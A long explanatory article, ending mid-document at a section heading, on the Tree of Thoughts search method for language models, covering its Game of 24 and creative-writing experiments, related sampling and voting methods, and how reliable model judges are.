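# Tree of Thoughts: how language models search by trial and error, and where it stops helping

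## Why a language model might need to search

Tree of Thoughts is a method for solving problems with a language model by trial and error. A program prompts the model for several possible next steps, has it rate the resulting partial solutions, drops the poor ones, and returns to an earlier point when the current attempt fails. Yao, Yu and colleagues introduced the method in May 2023 in *Tree of Thoughts*. They reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, solved 74% of a set of arithmetic puzzles with it, against 4% when the model wrote out its reasoning once from start to finish. They took the idea of searching a tree of partial solutions from work that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began in the 1950s. Search was worth adding to a language model because of the way such a model writes.

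### One token after another

A language model takes a piece of text and computes, for every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program always picks the most probable token, the same question gives the same answer each time. If it samples tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, ten runs can give ten different answers.

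Nothing in this loop deletes text, so a wrong number in the second line stays in the input for every line after it. The model can only contradict the error in later text, which models rarely did in 2021. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues wrote in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) that such models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors", and that a solution that goes off course soon becomes impossible to rescue.

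This hurts more as tasks get longer. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and nothing repairs a mistake. Then it gets through $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve for task length and find that the longest task the model completes with probability $s$ has about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps.

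Real models can do worse than the formula predicts, because their errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total, so the task required no planning. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell further. They hypothesize that this happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes.

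Reasoning models, which learn (mostly through reinforcement learning) to write at length before answering, largely escaped this effect in the same experiments. How well they recover from a bad start is less clear. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions to competition problems, changed the answer by 1 or 10, and gave the model the result as the start of its own reasoning. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the unaltered opening and 28.5% with the altered one. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted single faulty steps into the reasoning of nine open-weight models, which recovered almost every time. Recovery was least reliable for the smallest model and for early faults.

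These two results probably conflict less than they seem to. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, and the faulty step appeared among the model's own sound reasoning. Liao and colleagues gave their models a nearly complete argument for a wrong number. So early errors lead to wrong answers less often than they did in 2021, but they still lengthen the reasoning. A wrong step made the rest of the reasoning 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models, and almost five times as long in the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

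### One chain, many chains

The simplest way to improve a language model's weak reasoning is to have it write out its intermediate steps in a single pass. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called this chain of thought in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one of their problems, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. When the prompt included a worked example about tennis balls, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

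The benefit seems to come from the written steps themselves. It disappeared when Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or put the reasoning after the answer. But later tokens can build on an incorrect intermediate result as readily as on a correct one. Of 50 reasoning chains that ended in a wrong answer, Wei and colleagues judged 46% to be almost correct, with only a slip in calculation, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step.

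If one chain is fragile, a program can sample many. In self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced, the program samples a number of chains for the same question, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. With 40 chains, Google's PaLM model went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. (Current models are far past such scores. The figures matter here only for the size of the gain.)

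The vote works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. The correct answer still wins if the other 70% of answers are scattered over many different values. But if most of the faulty chains lead to the same wrong answer, extra samples only make that answer more certain to win. Voting also requires answers that can be matched and counted. Wang and colleagues restrict the method to questions whose answers come from a fixed set, since essays or proofs will hardly ever match word for word.

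Best-of-n replaces the vote with a score. The program samples n complete answers and keeps the one that a judge or a checker rates highest. A judge here is any scorer that can be wrong, usually another language model, while a checker is a program or formal system whose verdict is always right. Cobbe and colleagues built a judge by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem, labelling each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and training a second model to predict the label. For a new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score, a method *V-STaR* (2024) calls "Best-of-k". This improved results about as much as using a model thirty times larger.

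In that experiment, more search eventually made the results worse. Accuracy rose with the number of samples per problem up to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that a large enough set of solutions will include wrong ones that the judge rates highly.

Self-consistency and best-of-n generate each chain independently and compare the chains only when all of them are complete. If thirty chains out of forty go wrong at the same early step, the program still generates thirty full solutions from that mistake. It doesn't compare possible second steps or return to the last sound step of a failed chain to try a different continuation.

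### A tree with five states

One small puzzle is to combine 2, 3 and 7, using each number once, to make 13. Part of the tree of possible solutions looks like this.

- State A: the puzzle itself, with 2, 3 and 7 to use
  - State B, after writing "2 + 3 = 5": 5 and 7 remain
    - State C, after writing "5 + 7 = 12": only 12 remains, so the attempt has failed
  - State D, after writing "2 × 3 = 6": 6 and 7 remain
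    - State E, after writing "6 + 7 = 13": the puzzle is solved

Each equation is a thought, which is Yao and colleagues' term for a piece of text that serves as one intermediate step. A state is a partial solution, consisting of the problem and the thoughts chosen so far. B and D are branches of A because they continue it in different ways. The depth of a state is the number of thoughts it contains, so A has depth 0, B and D have depth 1, and C and E have depth 2. The full tree has many more branches, such as the one that begins with 7 − 3 = 4.

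The thought that leads to B, 2 + 3 = 5, is correct, but it makes 13 unreachable because 5 and 7 can yield only 12, 35, 2, −2 or a fraction. Checking each line for errors would not catch this mistake. Early mistakes of this kind matter most for search, and they were common in the 2023 puzzles, where about 60% of GPT-4's chains of thought had already failed after the first step.

A chain of thought is a single path down this tree, perhaps from A to B to C. Self-consistency and best-of-n take several such paths, each starting again at A. A search program can also backtrack, which means returning from C to an earlier state and trying another branch, first any that remain under B, then D. It can also prune. If a judge rates B as unsolvable because 5 and 7 cannot make 13, the program discards B and never generates C or anything else below it.

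Judging partial solutions could greatly reduce the number of steps a model has to generate. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model picks a workable continuation half the time at each step, and a single bad pick ruins the solution. Only one chain in 1,024 succeeds, so best-of-n with a perfect checker would need about a thousand complete chains on average, or about ten thousand steps. A program with a perfect judge of partial solutions would discard each bad step as it appeared and need about two tries per step, or twenty in total.

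The saving depends almost entirely on the judge. If it wrongly discards the good state one time in ten, and the program never reconsiders discarded states, the solution is lost in about 65% of such problems. Real tasks usually have several routes to a solution, and some bad steps can be repaired. But the example shows why a method that looks efficient in theory might perform worse in practice.

### Two papers in one month

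In May 2023, two papers released within days of each other proposed using a language model to search such a tree. Jieyi Long called the idea "Tree-of-Thought" and tried it on small Sudoku grids. Yao and colleagues, at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, posted their version, "Tree of Thoughts", on 17 May. They argued that existing prompting methods did not have the model explore different ways to continue a solution, or plan, look ahead or backtrack.

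In their account, anyone who wants to use the method must make four choices.

1. How to split the problem into thoughts. A thought can be a few words in a crossword, an equation in an arithmetic puzzle, or a paragraph-long plan for a piece of writing. It should be small enough for the model to produce varied and sensible candidates, and large enough for a judge to have something to go on. A single token is usually too little to judge, and a whole book is too much to write coherently in one go.
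2. How to propose thoughts. The program can send the same prompt several times and collect independent samples, which suits long thoughts that rarely come out the same twice. Or it can ask for a list of different candidates in one reply. That suits short thoughts such as equations, where independent samples would often be duplicates.
3. How to judge states. The model can rate each state separately, with a number or a label such as "sure" or "impossible", or it can compare several states and vote for the best. In either case the judge is the same language model under a different prompt, with no extra training.
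4. How to search. Breadth-first search extends all the kept states by one step, keeps the few with the best ratings, and repeats. Depth-first search follows the most promising branch until it reaches a solution or the rating drops below a threshold, and then backtracks.

Yao and colleagues also claim that the earlier prompting methods are special cases of theirs, with trees of limited depth and breadth. A direct answer is a tree with one step. A chain of thought is a tree in which every state has exactly one branch, and self-consistency is several such chains that share only the root, with a final vote in place of a judge. Self-refinement, in which a model criticises its own finished answer and rewrites it, fits only if a whole draft counts as a single thought. The claim is still useful because it means that any advantage over the older methods must come from the branching, judging and backtracking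 they lack.

The evidence for such an advantage was narrow at first. Yao and colleagues tested three tasks, which they describe as relatively simple, and none took more than about ten steps. Much larger searches have followed. In a survey of that work, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name two main bottlenecks: the computation that search uses and the quality of the scores that guide it. Both get worse with length, since a longer task has more states to process and more chances for the judge to be wrong. A proof, a change to a large program or an errand on a website can take hundreds of steps. Which part of the method limits it as tasks grow to that size: the proposer, the judge, the pruning, or the rule for choosing what to extend next?

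## Proposing and scoring steps: the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. Yao and colleagues got their most striking Tree of Thoughts result on this game, and they also used the game to test the proposer and the judge separately.

The Game of 24 is small enough for an ordinary program to try every sequence of steps in a fraction of a second. Each step replaces two of the numbers with a single result. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows six operations (a sum, a product, and a subtraction and a division in either order), so there are at most 36 first steps. Three numbers allow 18 steps and two numbers allow 6, which gives at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences. In *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026), a classical planning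 method that discards states containing nothing sufficiently new could prune 88.2% of the game's states on average.

Brute force can solve the Game of 24 without a language model. The game is useful as a test because brute force also identifies exactly which partial solutions can still reach 24, so researchers can check a model's proposals and ratings against that list.

### One game, step by step

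With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, only seven of the 36 possible first steps leave a way to reach 24. Four of these are 13 − 9, 10 − 4, 13 − 10 and 9 + 10, and the other three are the subtractions reversed, such as 9 − 13. The remaining 29 steps are correct arithmetic but make the puzzle unsolvable.

Yao (2023), in *tree of thought llm*, published the prompts with the code. The propose prompt contains one worked example, the numbers 2, 8, 8 and 14, followed by eight possible next steps. Each step ends with the numbers that remain, as in "14 - 8 = 6 (left: 2 6 8)". The program adds the current game's numbers below the example, and GPT-4 continues the pattern by listing steps for them. The example lists only eight of the 22 different steps that its numbers allow, so the proposer also does some pruning, because the judge never rates the steps it leaves out.

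GPT-4 also acts as the judge, and it receives only the remaining numbers, without the original puzzle or the equation that led to them. The judge's prompt begins "Evaluate if given numbers can reach 24" and gives eight worked examples, each with a few attempted combinations followed by a one-word verdict. The verdict is "sure" if a combination gives 24, "impossible" if the numbers are clearly too big or too small or if every option fails, and "likely" otherwise. Yao and colleagues call this last label "maybe" in their article, and it means little more than that a short attempt was inconclusive. Of the two examples labelled "likely", one can make 24 (5, 6 and 6, since 5 × 6 − 6 = 24) and the other cannot (5, 7 and 8).

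For each state, the program samples three verdicts and adds up their points, counting 20 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0.001 for "impossible". A comment in the code describes these values as ad hoc. One "sure" is worth far more than three "likely" verdicts, so the judge can promote a state by finding a solution in one of three tries, or by mistakenly answering "sure" once.

The first round might go as follows. The verdicts here are invented to show the mechanism, while the arithmetic and the scoring are real.

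| Proposed step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Three verdicts | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | yes | sure, sure, sure | 60 | yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | yes | sure, sure, likely | 41 | yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | yes | sure, likely, likely | 22 | yes |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | no | likely, likely, likely | 3 | yes |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | no | likely, likely, impossible | 2.001 | yes |
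| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | no | likely, impossible, impossible | 1.002 | no |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | no | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | no |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | no | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | no |

The program keeps the five highest-scoring states. In this example, two of them are dead ends, which does no harm as long as a good state is also among the five. The proposer also missed 9 + 10 = 19, the first step of the solution (9 + 10 − 13) × 4, but this doesn't matter because it found three other good steps.

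In the second round, the program sends the propose prompt once for each of the five states. The proposer can write 10 − 4 = 6 from 4, 4 and 10, 13 − 9 = 4 from 6, 9 and 13, and 9 − 3 = 6 from 3, 4 and 9. All three leave 4 and 6, which the judge should rate as "sure". The code treats two candidates as duplicates only if their whole text matches, so these three take up three of the five places even though they are the same position. In the third round, 4 × 6 = 24 leaves only 24. In the fourth, the model combines the equations into one expression, such as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24, and the judge rates whether that answer is correct.

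Nothing checks the arithmetic during the search. The program copies the remaining numbers from the model's text, so if the model wrote 13 − 9 = 5, the search would continue with 5 instead of 4. Separate code scores the finished expression by evaluating it exactly, but only after the search has ended.

The prompts give both Tree of Thoughts and the simplest baselines a little help with this particular game. The judge's prompt includes 4, 4 and 10 as a solved example, so the judge can copy the verdict on the best first step. The prompts for the two simplest baselines, direct answers and chain of thought, contain a full solution to 4, 9, 10 and 13, which was also the last of the 100 test games. That overlap could account for up to one percentage point of their scores, a noticeable share of 4%.

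### The search in symbols

Let $x$ be the puzzle, $G(s)$ the set of thoughts proposed for a state $s$, $V(s)$ the score of a state, $b$ the number of states to keep and $T$ the number of rounds. The search starts with $S_0 = \{x\}$. For each round $t = 1, \dots, T$ the program computes

$$S'_t = \{[s, z] : s \in S_{t-1},\ z \in G(s)\}$$

$$S_t = \text{the } b \text{ states in } S'_t \text{ with the highest } V$$

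The first line extends every kept state by every proposed thought, and the second keeps the best $b$ of the results. This is breadth-first search with a limit, also called beam search. In the main experiment $b$ was 5, and the search ran three rounds of equations, then a round that wrote out the answer.

If the proposer lists eight steps for each state, the judge rates 8 candidates in the first round and 40 in the second, compared with up to 36 and 648 in the full tree. But this version of the method never backtracks, so once a state falls out of the top five, the program cannot return to it, even if all five kept states turn out to be dead ends.

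### Results on 100 hard games

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games, numbers 901 to 1,000 in a list of 1,362 sorted by how long people take to solve them. An answer counted as a success if it was a valid expression that equalled 24 and used each given number once.

| Method | Used the truth about correctness? | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, average of 100 samples | no | 7.3% |
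| Chain of thought, average of 100 samples | no | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency over 100 chains | no | 9.0% |
| Refinement, up to 10 rounds | yes | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | yes | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | yes | 49% |
| Tree, keeping one state | not during the search | 45% |
| Tree, keeping five states | not during the search | 74% |

Three of the baselines benefited from a correctness check that the tree did not have while it searched. In refinement, the program flagged wrong answers and prompted the model to reflect and try again. For the two best-of-100 figures, Yao and colleagues counted a game as solved if any of the 100 samples was correct, which amounts to a best-of-n method with a perfect checker. The tree relied on GPT-4's own ratings and still solved more games, though it used far more tokens than a single chain.

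The best-of-100 figures also show that chains of thought tended to fail on the same games. If every chain had the same 4% chance on every game, 100 chains would include a correct one in about 98% of games. The actual figure was 49%, so GPT-4 must have solved some games fairly often and about half of them not once in 100 attempts. Sampling more chains would therefore have helped much less than one would expect from the 4% average.

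Tree of Thoughts had most of its advantage even when it kept only one state at each step, solving 45% of games. This version lists several next steps, takes the one with the best rating and discards the rest. So on this game, listing and comparing alternatives before choosing one seems to have added about 41 percentage points over a plain chain of thought, and keeping five states added 29 more.

### Where the chains of thought failed

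Roughly 60% of chains of thought failed at the first step, meaning that the first equation was invalid or left numbers that could not make 24. For example, a model given 4, 9, 10 and 13 can no longer make 24 once it has written "4 + 9". A random first step would fail 81% of the time with those numbers, so GPT-4's choices may have been only moderately better than chance.

The first step was probably no harder than the later ones. About 40% of chains got past it, and nine in ten of those failed in the two remaining steps, leaving only 4% with a correct answer. That is a failure rate of roughly 68% per step, slightly higher than the first step's 60%. The first step accounted for most of the failures because every chain attempted it, while fewer than half reached the second.

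When a model continues from a dead state, the error often doesn't show until the end. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes this in small models trained on Countdown, a version of the game in which the target can be any number. When models that could not plan ahead reached the last equation with numbers that could not make the target, they often wrote a false equation. Only 54.8% of final equations were true in the model that planned best, and 42.3% in the next best.

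In the tree search, the judge looks ahead from the remaining numbers before the program commits to a step. This is fairly easy because at most three numbers remain, and a few lines of trial and error will often find a solution if there is one.

### Reruns, and how to count five answers

The 74% comes from a single run in a notebook. Yao later repeated the experiment with the published code and got 69%. The documentation's explanation for the difference, randomness in GPT-4's output, is plausible because with 100 games and a success rate near 74%, chance alone can move a score by four or five points.

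A larger discrepancy is harder to explain. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites another group's result, in which GPT-4 with the tree solved only 41% of 100 randomly chosen games. If those games came from a similar list, they should on average be easier than numbers 901 to 1,000. The other group may have used a different version of GPT-4 or different settings. The 74% result looks favourable and may not be typical.

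It is also unclear from the documentation what the 74% measures. When the search keeps five states, it ends with five answers. The evaluation script prints two success rates: the average share of the five answers that are correct, and the share of games in which at least one is correct. The 74% seems more likely to be the second, because the first would require an average of 3.7 correct answers out of five per game.

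If so, the tree search also had some help from an exact check that picked out the correct answer among five. Part of the rise from 45% to 74% would then come from having five answers instead of one. But this doesn't change the comparison with best-of-100, where GPT-4 had a hundred chances per game and solved 49%. In ordinary use, a program would return the answer with the highest rating, as the short demonstration in the repository does. This would probably lower the success rate only slightly, because checking whether a finished expression equals 24 is much easier than finding one.

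### Swapping the proposer and the judge

To find out whether proposing or scoring steps mattered more, Yao and colleagues ran the tree search with GPT-3.5, a weaker OpenAI model, in one or both roles.

| | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 as proposer | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-4 as proposer | 64% | 74% |

Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the proposer added 45 points when GPT-3.5 was the judge and 43 when GPT-4 was. Upgrading the judge in the same way added 12 points with GPT-3.5 as the proposer and 10 with GPT-4. These results support Yao and colleagues' conclusion that proposing thoughts is the bottleneck in this game. With only 100 games per combination, luck could account for part of a 10-point difference, but not for part of one above 40.

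The program's design suggests why. It keeps the top five states, so a good state that the judge underrates can still be kept, and a bad one that it overrates takes only one of the five places. Errors by the proposer are harder to repair. If it leaves out every step that keeps 24 within reach, or writes down the wrong remaining numbers, even a better judge has no good option to choose.

Later work with a small model is consistent with this. In *Offline Learning and Forgetting for Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on Countdown puzzles and then ran it with a tree search on 100 Games of 24. It solved between 24% and 31% of them, depending on how they had trained it. Tree search did not make up for the small model's weakness, though we cannot tell from this experiment whether the model was weak at proposing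 steps or at judging them.

The swap experiment compares two particular models in each role, on a puzzle where the judge has to look at most two operations ahead, so it is weak evidence about long tasks. When a solution is fifty steps away, trying a few combinations gives the judge little information, and rating steps could easily become a bigger weakness than proposing them.

### The game in 2025 and 2026

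Newer search programs solve most or all instances of the original puzzle. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports solving 81% with fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts needs. In *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a program that searches forward from the four numbers and backward from 24 solved 100%. Ordinary code matches the results of the two searches without calling the model, so part of the gain comes from giving the model less to do. In the same comparison, an earlier tree method called Forest of Thought solved 93.7%, and the best of the other tree methods solved 85.4%.

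How well models play without outer search is a better test of whether they still need it. Reasoning models do their trial and error inside a single chain of thought, and in early 2025 this often wasn't enough. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of an easier set of games and 27% of a harder one. It made no calculation errors, but it stopped searching too soon and wrongly concluded that no solution existed. The reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 did not do much better on the harder set, and some models instead kept reasoning until they crashed or gave up.

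*A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) gives results for somewhat stronger models.

| Model, without outer search | Easier games | Harder games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86% | 65% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 85% | 22% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62% | 32% |

These scores are not directly comparable with the 74% from 2023, since the games were different. They may also understate what the models could do, because once a model had wrongly labeled one game unsolvable, it became more likely to do the same with later ones, so several games apparently shared one conversation.

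In *MIRAGE* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 99.2% of its games, far higher than the scores in *A Fragile Number Sense*. MIRAGE trains a selector to choose one or more "perspectives" on a problem and has the model reason from each. It used an average of 1.13 perspectives per problem on this game, so the model usually wrote a single chain. The result comes from one run, but the gap between the two papers is too large for chance to explain.

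The choice of games and prompts probably accounts for most of the difference in results. If a model from early 2025 could solve nearly every game in one set with little more than a well-chosen prompt, the Game of 24 no longer shows a need for outer search. The other results show that inner search was still unreliable in 2025, particularly in deciding when to stop. All the models tested are at least a year old, so their scores are best read as a lower bound on what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Any model that can run code can also write a program that solves the game by brute force.

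Countdown allows harder puzzles. In an example from *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026), the numbers are 86, 28, 13 and 31 and the target is 96. One solution is 86 + 28 = 114, 31 − 13 = 18 and 114 − 18 = 96. The paper's small model, trained on 500,000 four-number puzzles like this one, solved 93.8% of new ones without any outer search, and 98.9% after much longer training.

Results drop sharply when the puzzle has five numbers. There are up to 60 possible first steps, each leaving a four-number puzzle, so there are up to 60 times as many sequences. In *Breaking Diffusion* (2026), the best model solved 44.4% of these puzzles by repeatedly revising a complete draft of the solution. LLaMA-13B, a 2023 language model from Meta that writes from left to right, reached 7.4% after fine-tuning on the same data. Both models were trained specially for the puzzle, so their results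 are weak evidence of how well a current frontier model would do.

Adding a sixth number multiplies the number of sequences by another 90, to about 21 million. *ChainSearch* (2026) uses this version as a reasoning benchmark and notes that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast as the list of numbers grows. A computer can still check all 21 million sequences easily, but that is far too many for a search that calls a language model at every state, so the proposer has to leave out almost all of the possible steps before any judge has rated them.

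## Sampling whole plans and voting: creative writing

In the Game of 24, the judge rates whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, which has a correct answer, but there is no correct answer to whether a plan for a short story is promising. For tasks like story writing, Yao and colleagues changed how the program proposes and judges thoughts. The program collects several independent plans instead of asking for a list, and the model compares the plans instead of rating each one alone.

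Tree of Thoughts introduced a writing task to test this version. Each of the 100 inputs was four random sentences, and the model had to write a four-paragraph passage with each paragraph ending in one of them. GPT-4 could usually put the sentences in the right places, so the test measured how coherent the passage was.

### Five plans, five passages, ten votes

The program sends GPT-4 the same prompt five times and gets five short plans. (Yao and colleagues had the model list several thoughts in one reply only when the thoughts were short, such as equations, because separate samples would often duplicate them.) The program then puts all five plans into one prompt, with instructions to analyse the choices and name the most promising one, and samples five replies. It keeps the plan with the most votes. GPT-4 writes five passages from that plan, and the program takes five more votes to choose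 which passage to return.

For a set $S$ of candidate states, the formula for one vote is

$$V(s) = \mathbf{1}[s = s^*], \qquad s^* \sim p^{\text{vote}}(s^* \mid S)$$

Here $s^*$ is the state that the judge names, and $V$ is 1 for that state and 0 for the rest. Five votes might give the plans totals of 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Because the judge sees the whole set, the same plan can win in one set and lose in another. Repeating the vote evens out the randomness of sampling, but it can't correct a bias that affects every vote.

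Comparing drafts should be easier than scoring them because the judge doesn't need a fixed standard. A judge that scores each passage alone may use the scale differently from one call to the next. Yao and colleagues also had GPT-4 score finished passages from 1 to 10, and repeated scores for the same passage had a standard deviation of about 0.56. At that level of noise, single scores would put two passages in the wrong order about one time in five even if their true scores differed by 0.63, the average gap between chain-of-thought and Tree of Thoughts passages. Scores can also tie, which leaves the program no basis for choosing.

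### What the tree gained

Yao and colleagues compared Tree of Thoughts with a direct answer and with a chain of thought, in which the model wrote one plan and then one passage. They also tried refinement, where GPT-4 reread its passage and either declared it "perfectly coherent" or rewrote it, up to five times.

| Method | Average coherence score from GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6.19 |
| Chain of thought | 6.93 |
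| Tree | 7.56 |
| Direct answer, then refinement | 7.67 |
| Tree, then refinement | 7.91 |

Some of the paper's authors also compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which came from the tree and which from the chain of thought. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the chain's in 21, and found the other 38 similarly coherent. If the two methods were equally good, a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. These readers had a stake in the result, but their blind comparison is still better evidence than the scores, because GPT-4 wrote the passages, voted on them and graded them. Choosing passages by GPT-4's votes will tend to raise GPT-4's grades even if other readers notice no improvement.

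The tree helped GPT-3.5, a weaker model, more than it helped GPT-4. It raised GPT-3.5's average score from 5.16 with a chain of thought to 6.62, not far below GPT-4's score with a single chain. For GPT-4, the tree cost about 32 cents per passage, compared with 7 cents for a chain. The same sampling and voting helped little on questions that GPT-4 already answered well. Accuracy rose from 86% to 90% on 100 school mathematics problems and from 82% to 83% on 100 yes-or-no questions, differences small enough to be due to chance.

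### Was branching the cause?

Refining a single direct answer, which involves no branching, scored 0.11 points higher than the tree. That lead is probably too small to mean much, but the result shows that a program can get about the same gain in GPT-4's scores without comparing alternatives. Refinement added 1.48 points to a direct answer but only 0.35 to the tree's output. Refinement and the tree may fix many of the same faults, or GPT-4 may rarely give scores much above 8.

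In the Game of 24, by contrast, refinement solved far fewer games than tree search. Refinement can improve a mostly sound passage one sentence at a time, but an expression that equals 23 usually needs a different first step, which would explain why backing up and branching matter more in the game.

These results don't establish that refinement is the better method for prose. Its lead rests only on GPT-4's scores, because the readers never compared refined passages with those from the tree search. Refinement also aimed directly at coherence, the quality GPT-4 then graded, while voting was based more generally on which choice was most promising.

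The experiment also lacks a control to isolate the effect of branching. The tree kept one plan and never went back to the others, so the method was best-of-five applied twice, first to plans and then to passages. Yao and colleagues could have sampled five complete chains of thought, each with its own plan, and voted once on the finished passages. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether choosing a plan early contributed anything beyond choosing a passage at the end.

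A later experiment measured the effects of revising and choosing separately. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a model to find weak phrases in a draft and rewrite them. For each of 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, they generated 20 edited versions and scored them with a judge trained on professional writers' edits. Nine professional writers then ranked three versions of each text (1 was best). The first draft had an average rank of 2.26, a randomly chosen edit 2.09, and the highest-scoring edit 1.58, so most of the improvement came from choosing among the edits. The random edit also had a slight advantage, because the program had already discarded any edit that scored below the first draft.

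This supports best-of-n, but a tree also chooses among unfinished drafts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of choice in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, using small open-weight models to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions. Choosing among complete answers beat a single direct answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 with forty. One round of revision based on the judge's feedback also helped every time.

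Beam search over partial answers was less reliable. On the science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 with a direct answer and between 40.5 and 54.8 with beam search. On the medical questions, it scored 52.2 with a direct answer and 66.0 with the best judge and the largest search. The judges in these experiments had a list of marking criteria for each question. A judge of fiction has no such list, so unfinished drafts would probably be even harder to assess.

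Good evidence supports revising prose drafts and choosing among finished ones, but much less supports pruning early, the step that distinguishes tree search from best-of-n.

### Can a model judge prose?

The gain from choosing a draft depends on how good the judge is and how much the drafts differ. If draft quality and the judge's ratings both follow a bell curve, the draft it picks from five beats the average draft by about

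$$1.16 \, r \, \sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among the drafts, and $r$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and true quality. The factor 1.16 is how far the best of five random draws lies above the mean, in standard deviations. If either $r$ or $\sigma$ is zero, the extra drafts are wasted.

For literary quality, $r$ seems to be low unless the judge has special training. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 4,729 pairs of texts for which people, mostly experts, had chosen the better one. Random guessing would match the human choice half the time.

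| Judge | Agreement with the human choice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.0% |
| o1 | 51.7% |
| o3 | 64.3% |
| Judge trained on professional edits | 74.3% |

GPT-4o did worse than guessing because it favoured machine-written prose. In one part of the collection, which paired human texts with machine texts, it agreed with the experts only 7.5% of the time. o3 reached 67.7% on the same pairs, so this bias may be weaker in newer models. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier.

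A judge's bias towards machine prose matters less within a tree, because a machine wrote every candidate. The judge has to tell one machine draft from another, and scoring can be a very poor way to do that. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.3 70B score 100 human stories and 100 stories by five newer models on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave every machine story a 5 for creativity, originality and fluency, so a program using those scores would have had to choose among the machine stories at random. Human readers gave the machine stories an average of 3.27 for creativity and the human stories 3.16, a difference that could easily be chance.

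Comparing two stories directly avoids the ties, but it doesn't guarantee a good choice. *LitBench* (2025) describes a judge trained on human preferences that agreed with people 78% of the time. When it chose between newly generated stories, readers preferred its choice by only 57% to 41%. The best judge without such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than chance on those stories.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Writing-RL* (2025), an Alibaba model that compared pairs of long texts reached an agreement of 0.75 with human judges. Coherence, which Yao and colleagues measured, also seems easier to judge than literary merit. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two open-weight models agreed with experts on the coherence of summaries much more closely than crowd workers did.

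Perfect agreement isn't a realistic target, since people disagree with each other. When experts compared research reports in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, while a model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. The comparison used only ten pairs of reports, so the difference could be luck.

### When the drafts are too alike

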